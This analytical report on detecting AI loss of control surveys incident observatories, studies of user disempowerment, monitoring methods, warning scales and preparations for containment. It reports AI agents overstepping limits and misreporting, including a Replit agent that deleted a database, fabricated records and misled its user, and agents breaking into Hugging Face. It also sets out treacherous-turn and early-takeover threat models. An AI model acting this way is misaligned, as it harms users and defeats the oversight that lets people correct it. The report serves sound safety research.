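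Delay could make a reform either harder or easier. In the earlier invented example, the handover to AI became irreversible after six years, so a three-year reform had to start before year 3, when AI made 8% of key decisions. If weaker courts and less experienced officials added six months to the reform for every year of delay, it would have to start before year 2, when AI made 4% of them. If better AI instead shortened the reform by three months for every year of delay, as Davidson might hope, the government could wait until just before year 4, when AI made 16%.

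## Attempts to detect quiet loss of control

To start a reform when AI makes 8% or 16% of key decisions, a government needs somebody to measure that share, and apparently nobody does. Researchers have begun with what is easier to observe, such as agents that disobey their users, conversations in which people let AI judge for them, and software that does more inside an organisation than its managers realise.

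### What users notice

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for posts in which people share screenshots or logs of AI systems misbehaving. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and its first five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

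They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the people in charge. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system disobeys openly or conceals something harmless. Despite the observatory's name, its cases are control incidents rather than losses of control.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model removed obviously irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
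| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

To score 5, an incident needs a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation has to be more likely than an innocent one. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to a widely used piece of free software, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer after he rejected it.

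The observatory's main advantage is speed. Most AI incident databases rely on news stories and can take weeks to add a case, while software can collect a post within minutes.

### Explaining the fivefold rise

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. More talk about AI explains only some of the increase, because posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and general complaints about AI by 1.3. The same model scored all the posts, so a change of grader did not cause the increase.

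Wider use could explain much more. The number of incidents the observatory finds depends on three things:

*incidents found = uses of AI × misbehaviour per use × share of cases that users post with clear evidence*

If use of AI agents grew by a factor of 3.5 and users became 1.4 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise by a factor of 4.9 (3.5 × 1.4) even if the systems behaved no worse than before. If use grew by a factor of only 2.5, with the same change in posting, misbehaviour per use would have to rise by a factor of 1.4 to reach that count. Fast growth in use is plausible because OpenClaw, a popular free tool for running agents, and several new coding models came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes without knowing how many interactions went well. The figures are decent evidence that more people were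 encountering such behaviour, but weak evidence that the models had become more prone to it.

The totals are also inexact. The researchers tested the grading model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other, but 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors. If the model wrongly passed one in every 500 of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 would be mistakes. Some duplicates also remained. Five posts about the coding company Replit were counted as five incidents, although two were later reports of events already on the list. The best known of these events, the deletion of a customer's database, happened in July 2025, before the study period began. However, a handful of duplicates could not produce a fivefold rise.

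Later figures have not risen steadily. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 in total. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) also reports the July increase. Both months were below the 319 of the previous winter, though this comparison holds only if the method stayed the same. News of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face may also have prompted people to post in July.

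The main weakness of attempts to detect quiet loss of control is that they depend on somebody noticing it. For months, replies from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to one user referred to review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. The chatbot acknowledged this only when the user challenged it. A user who never became suspicious would not have posted about it, just as statistics on dwell time (how long intruders stay in a network before they are detected) leave out intruders nobody has found. People who work in hospitals, banks and ministries often can't publish what they see. AI companies have far more data. In September, Parekh (2026) drew attention in *AI* to an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

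### What users like

People may also fail to complain because they are satisfied. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study Anthropic published in January 2026. David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this study and the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

The researchers studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, a language model graded the conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, with values that were not really their own, or acting against their own values.

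| Category | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that people are persecuting them | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude declares that a user's partner is behaving badly, and the user accepts the verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes an emotional message to a relative, and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

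Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 7,700 severe cases of the first kind every day.

Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not say what caused the increase. It might have come from a change in Claude, in who gave ratings, or in what they discussed.

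Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more highly than others. Ratings were lower than average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, which they often regretted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well. A company that relied on ratings or complaints would therefore miss some of the worst cases, and might train its models to produce more of them.

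The study measures the potential for harm within a conversation, and the researchers could not follow users afterwards. It covers one company's consumer product, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it because the conversations are private. It also reveals little about society as a whole. A person can ask Claude to settle every argument with their partner and still vote, work and organise as effectively as before. A civil servant can write excellent prompts and check every answer while their ministry becomes unable to work without AI.

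### What happens inside an organisation

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to the ministry's: whether outsiders could detect loss of control through open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. They interviewed 14 experts from fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety, weapons proliferation and human rights investigations, and kept them anonymous so that they could speak freely.

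The paper describes two threats. One is an agent that escapes the system where it started and acquires resources for itself. The other is an agent that an institution has deployed legitimately but goes beyond what the institution intended.

| | Escaped agent | Agent drifting inside an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Typical traces | Unexpected outside connections, copies on cloud servers, and traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Purchasing records, budgets, regulatory filings, and explanations that do not match what the agent did |
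| Who can see them | Mainly cloud and AI companies | The public can see some records; the institution holds the rest |
| Main difficulty | Outsiders need access to private data | The public records are indirect evidence |

Bollinger and colleagues rate signs of copying as very valuable but hard to obtain without a regulator's powers. They rate purchasing and budget records as easy to obtain but only moderately useful. This seems right, because a ministry's accounts can show that it is spending more on AI and less on staff, but not whether its officials still overrule the AI when they should.

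They would work on the drifting agent first because it needs only abilities that AI systems already have, and investigators can begin with existing methods. Developers also do most of their testing before release, so they may miss problems that appear only when an agent works with an institution's old software and busy staff. Escape required abilities that no system had fully demonstrated when the paper came out in June 2026. That last reason weakened a few weeks later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although they still depended on OpenAI's computers.

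The interviews gave another reason to look inside institutions. As an agent proves useful, people check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up. The agent itself might not change, so somebody would have to monitor the staff as well as the software. Bollinger and colleagues found that no existing technical framework covers this.

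The paper seems to overstate what outsiders can do in one respect. The lead its interviewees trusted most was network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. The paper says monitors could follow this lead without privileged access, but it also acknowledges that the companies are the ones who can see this traffic. An independent monitor would probably need an agreement with them. The methods are also untested, because there has been no confirmed loss of control to test them on.

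### Two accounts of the AWS outage

The paper's example of a problem that emerges after deployment is a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In its account, a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also include the incident and identify the agent as Amazon's Kiro tool, but caution that the full details are not public.

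Amazon gave a different account in February 2026, after the *Financial Times* reported the incident. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically access controls that staff had set up wrongly, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. It did not affect computing, storage or databases, and Amazon had received no customer enquiries about it. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

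Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the user. Even if its explanation is right, the agent may also have made a bad decision, because access controls determine what an agent can do, not what it tries to do. But Amazon is in the best position to know which services failed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' description, "a 13-hour outage of AWS infrastructure", suggests something much larger than the loss of a billing tool in one region.

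The outage is also a poor example of slow drift, since it was sudden and the people responsible for the service could see it. But if Amazon's account is correct, it shows how an organisation can give an agent more access than it realises and find out only when something breaks.

### From an observation to a warning

Someone still has to decide when observations like these amount to a warning. During the Cold War, military intelligence analysts listed the things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and then watched for them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, adapted this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), after four closed meetings with experts, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises.

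They call a behaviour to watch for an *indicator* and a documented case of it an *indication*. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training) and drift (a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release). They use the indications in a scale of severity.

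| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research and tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
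| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

Deception illustrates how an observation might become a warning. The indicator is that a system systematically creates false beliefs in people. One indication is the Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and told its user that the data couldn't be restored, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count the case as self-preservation and scheming, so it shows three indicators, as well as concealment and harm.

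These features match most of the description of Level 4. But the case was also isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2, and the scale doesn't make clear whether an event must meet every criterion for a level. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That test would put the Replit case below Level 4. Two officials could therefore assign different levels to the same evidence, which an escalation threshold is supposed to prevent. IST doesn't assign a level to the case or to the current state of the world.

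The framework also has a gap in its coverage of quiet loss of control. IST expects AI to gain influence over society gradually, but all seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, and none measures how much people depend on them. Drift is the only indicator that is gradual by definition, and the evidence for it is thin. The main study IST cites found that OpenAI's models behaved differently in June 2023 than in March, but OpenAI had updated them in between, so the study is not evidence that ordinary use gradually makes a model's behaviour less safe.

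In December, IST's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose organisations are running 100,000 AI systems, 10 of which are out of control, and a monitor detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other systems.

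| | Out of control | Under control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | About 98,990 | About 98,991 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes two days to investigate, about nine people would need a year to find nine real cases. Staff who had seen a hundred false alarms in a row would be tempted to dismiss the next one, and a quiet loss of control would produce no blackout or ransom note to change their minds.

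If a second check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 8 of the 9 real cases and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. But two monitors that read the same logs may well make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to combine different sources, such as user reports, company logs and staff interviews.

Working out a monitor's error rate also requires knowing which of its alarms were real. Investigators could check an alarm about the Replit agent by comparing the database with its backup. No such check exists for a ministry's reliance on AI, so nobody could work out the error rate of a monitor for it.

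### Signs that people are losing influence

None of the four efforts directly observes the economic, cultural and political losses predicted in the gradual disempowerment argument. If a company replaced its staff with well-behaved AI, the observatory would find nothing and no warning level would change. To detect such losses, governments would need to measure what people can still do.

| Possible measure | A worrying result | What else could cause it |
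|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages | It falls for many years | An ageing population or a tax reform |
| Deliberate errors placed in AI recommendations | Officials catch fewer of them each year | The errors have become harder to spot |
| Planned days without AI | Essential services take longer to recover, or cannot | Poor planning for that particular day |
| How often laws follow public opinion when the largest AI owners disagree | It happens less and less | The disputes have moved to more technical subjects |

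The wage-tax figure would be the easiest to collect, because finance ministries already have the data. But a low figure alone would not prove that people had lost influence. Norway's government gets much of its revenue from oil, for example, and its citizens still appear to have influence over it.

The test with deliberate errors would help show whether officials still check an AI system's recommendations. If they accept 99% of them, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. Suppose a tax office secretly adds 100 wrong recommendations each year, of similar difficulty, and corrects them before they affect anyone. Staff catch 80 in the first year, 60 in the second and 35 in the third. The acceptance rate for ordinary recommendations might stay at 99% throughout, but the falling catch rate would show that staff were losing the ability or the will to overrule the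 system. The result would apply only to that office, so a country would need many such tests to assess its whole government.

Publication delays would make any of these measures less useful. In the earlier example of a share that doubles every year, statistics published a year late would show 4% when the true figure reached 8%, and by then it would already be too late to start a three-year reform. The government would therefore have to set its escalation threshold below 4%, where the published figures would look even less alarming.

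## Which preparations serve both kinds of loss

One kind of loss of control can turn into the other. A society that AI has weakened for years may collapse within days, and an AI system that has hidden for years may start to act openly. Preparations are therefore most valuable if they work before anyone knows which kind of loss is under way.

### How one kind turns into the other

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk that an extremely capable AI system causes one abrupt catastrophe. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms weaken economies, governments and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

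Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. This is a thought experiment, and she does not estimate how likely it is. The scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions might run smoothly without people.

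*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who organise to resist. This is a fair criticism. Resistance might stop the decline, or it might turn a quiet loss into a noisy one sooner by causing open political conflict.

A loss of control could also start with a system that hides its goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with goals its developers would reject behaves well while they can still retrain it or switch it off, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, points out that such a system would be hard to detect because it would be trying to conceal its intentions.

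The system might not be able to wait that long. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting is risky for the AI too, so less capable systems might try to seize power early. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests that a system might take large risks if it knew its developer would soon replace it. A failed attempt would give people a warning. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in charge.

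### What waiting for a warning costs

Kasirzadeh's scenario includes many small warnings, but the first one large enough to unite people may be the shock that causes the collapse. A large warning can also use up the capacity to respond to it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help. Governments might spend all their effort on the disease while AI development continued. Investigators might never establish that AI played a part, just as they still have not established where COVID-19 came from.

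Years without an incident may provide little reassurance if a system is hiding dangerous goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is, and that a safe system never raises a false alarm. If a hiding system had a 50% chance of giving itself away each year, three years without an incident would reduce the 10% to about 1.4%. If the yearly chance were 5%, the same three years would reduce it only to about 8.7%. More capable systems would probably make fewer mistakes, so waiting provides the least information about the systems that are most dangerous.

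Waiting still makes sense for some measures. A government should want strong evidence before it shuts down a national network, but it needs much less to pay for a manual backup, which it can abandon later if the danger turns out to be small.

### Whether a circuit breaker can stop a slow loss

Gruetzemacher's framework matches the response to the cause. If an AI system is working against people, he recommends that officials escalate in steps, first isolating a single system, then shutting down data centres and networks, and in the most extreme case shutting down power and factories. Each step would need approval from a higher authority and would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. As a rough guide, a measure is justified when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measure would.

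For accidental losses of control, he recommends circuit breakers that reset quickly. These are politically easy to adopt because stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them.

Officials can choose between the two only if they know whether they face an adversary. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell. If officials mistook a hiding system's actions for an accident, a breaker that reset quickly would let the system continue.

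That group includes gradual disempowerment, which he calls "slow capture". But he also says that circuit breakers are for events that move too fast or systems that are too tightly linked. Slow capture takes years, and there is no single system to disconnect.

Resetting would be a problem too. After a trading halt, the same traders resume trading, but a ministry that had lost its trained staff would stop working if a breaker disconnected its AI. Gruetzemacher wants a broken circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default, which is sensible for trading software but could be deadly in a hospital that can't work without AI.

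A breaker might work better if it stopped further delegation and left the existing AI running. In the earlier example, AI's share of key decisions doubles every year. Suppose a law automatically freezes delegation when that share reaches 4%, in year 2. Ministers could argue until year 5 and finish the three-year reform in year 8, with the share still at 4%. Without the freeze, the change would have become irreversible in year 6. Even if the statistics were a year out of date, the freeze would begin at 8% and the reform could still succeed.

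This version is an inference from Gruetzemacher's framework, although his list of breakers includes the similar ideas of limiting the rate of autonomous decisions and requiring human checkpoints. It would need a reliable measure of AI's share, which nobody has, and a sensible limit on that share. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists finding such tipping points as research still to be done. Organisations that wanted to keep automating would have a reason to record AI decisions as human ones. Chin concludes that much of the work of managing a gradual loss would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

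### Limiting what an AI system can reach

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues grade losses of control mainly by economic cost. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They used the same estimate to represent both how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to stop. They count events that cost less than about $1.4 billion only as deviations, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment.

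These grades could help officials decide how strongly to respond to a visible disaster, but they would be little help with a slow loss of influence, which might cause no economic loss while output was growing.

Stix and colleagues' idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful for both kinds of loss. In this state, AI systems have, or could acquire, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, whether through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues compare this to sitting on a powder keg. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may be unable to say when they lost it.

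They expect society to reach this state because competition rewards companies and governments that give AI more access, and they argue that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction were 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one would be about 39% over 50 years and 63% over 100. But a country could take access back, which would stop the risk from building up. The argument therefore supports keeping delegation reversible more than it supports expecting disaster.

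Stix and colleagues recommend limiting three things:

| What to limit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What the system is for and where it operates | An army uses AI to transcribe archives but not to choose targets |
| Affordances | What the system can reach | An assistant has no access to an email account |
| Permissions | What the system may do with its access | An agent can read a social media site but not post on it |

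The main advantage of these limits is that people can apply them without knowing whether a system is dangerous. Stix and colleagues accept that the limits make AI less useful, so commercial and military pressure will weaken them. A very capable system might also persuade people to give it more access.

Technical limits of this kind are less effective against a quiet loss. An AI adviser that can only write recommendations has almost no permissions, yet it may end up making a ministry's decisions if officials approve everything it writes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats control as a property of the whole system of people and machines, which can become unsafe even when every part works as intended. A limit on delegated authority should therefore cover the officials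 too, for instance by reserving some decisions for people who have studied the case without AI.

### Seven preparations compared

Apparently nobody has tested the same set of preparations against both kinds of loss, so the ratings below are inferences from the frameworks and the earlier cases.

| Preparation | What it speeds up | Value in a noisy loss | Value in a quiet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Detection and attribution | High, if it covers early signs | Low, because there may be no incident |
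| Independent monitoring | Detection and attribution | High | High, if monitors study institutions as well as AI |
| Ability to run services without AI | Decision and recovery | High | High |
| Shutdown drills | Containment; in a quiet loss, detection | High | Medium |
| Emergency powers | Decision and containment | High | Low, and possibly harmful |
| Limits on delegated authority | Containment; they also delay the point of no return | High | Medium, or high if they cover officials too |
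| Reviews that require renewed consent | Decision | Low once an emergency starts | High, if refusal is realistic |

The case is strongest for being able to run services without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that dependence makes switching AI off disruptive, and that backup systems, human skills and tested procedures reduce the disruption. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that in an emergency, leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can survive it. His priorities include food, medicine and electricity.

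In the earlier hospital example, ministers took three days to agree to disconnect the networks, and the whole response took nine. If the hospitals could work on paper, ministers might agree in one day and the whole response might take seven. In a quiet loss, the same ability delays the point of no return, because people who can still do the work can take it back from AI. But training people for jobs that AI does better costs money. Companies under competitive pressure will want to cut that spending, so governments would probably have to require backups for essential services and help pay for them.

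Shutdown drills show whether a documented backup actually exists. They also let staff practice disconnecting systems, which speeds up containment. Drills can also expose a quiet loss. If an office needs two hours to switch to manual work one year and two days the next, it has become more dependent on its AI, even if the AI has never made a mistake. A drill reveals much less if staff have spent weeks preparing for it.

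Reporting and monitoring need a wider scope to serve both kinds of loss. Gruetzemacher thinks developers are probably the only ones who can stop a hostile AI system before containing it requires measures that affect public infrastructure, and he wants each developer to have rules for reporting worrying behaviour. The July break-in supports his view, since OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before Hugging Face did. A quiet loss might never produce such a report, so agencies could also report each year which tasks they can no longer do without AI.

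Kasirzadeh proposes separate monitoring bodies for different sectors, combined with central oversight of the most advanced AI. The sector bodies would share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. This seems sensible, because dependence on AI might look harmless in banking, health and transport separately, even if all three relied on the same few AI companies.

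Scheduled reviews are useful mainly when no event forces a decision. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing the limits they propose at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A stronger version, which they do not propose, would end an AI system's authority on a fixed date unless a named official or a legislature renewed it. OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts similarly makes stopping the default.

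The interval between reviews affects whether the government can start the reform in time. In the example with the doubling share, the reform has to start before year 3. Annual reviews would give the government two chances to start it, in years 1 and 2. A review every two years would give it one, and a review every four years would come too late.

A review can also become a formality if nobody in the office can do the work any more, because the official then has to renew the system's authority whatever the review finds. If the office held a shutdown drill shortly before each review, the official would at least know whether they could refuse.

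### Where the preparations conflict

Emergency powers could solve a noisy loss of control but make a quiet one worse. Gruetzemacher writes that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off future choices. Kasirzadeh describes a related spiral in which surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance, weakening democracy. A government that kept control of networks and data centres after an attack might respond faster to the next one, but it would be harder for citizens to hold to account.

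One safeguard is to make the powers expire, as British emergency regulations do within 30 days. But Gruetzemacher wants measures against a hostile AI system to continue until officials have verified that it is gone, and a system might hide for much longer than 30 days. As a compromise, which he does not propose, the legislature could renew the powers for short periods after hearing evidence from someone outside the government. Legislators would still have to judge whether a lack of attacks meant the system was gone or waiting.

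Using AI to respond faster creates a different conflict. Hugging Face's AI analysts reconstructed an attack in hours instead of days, and few defenders would give up that advantage. Vermeer suggested building an AI to hunt down an escaped system, but Gruetzemacher warns that such an AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* expects that after an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, people would most likely turn to AI for defence instead of restricting it.

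Defenders seem likely to become dependent on defensive AI, although these sources do not discuss this. Each attack would give them a reason to automate more, until they could not work without the AI. If they then found a fault in it during an attack, they could not safely switch it off. They could reduce this risk by using AI to sort evidence while simple automatic rules cut connections, and by having a few people practise the analysis by hand. This would cost more, and the manual analysis would be slower.

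Preparation might influence when a hostile system acts. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences and credible containment plans to deter an AI system from trying to take control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a possible security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to try to shut it down. Visible shutdown plans might then provoke an early attempt to take control. An early attempt would probably be easier to defeat because the system would be weaker, but it could still do great harm. Manual backups are less likely to provoke one, since hospitals and power companies also need them for storms and software failures.
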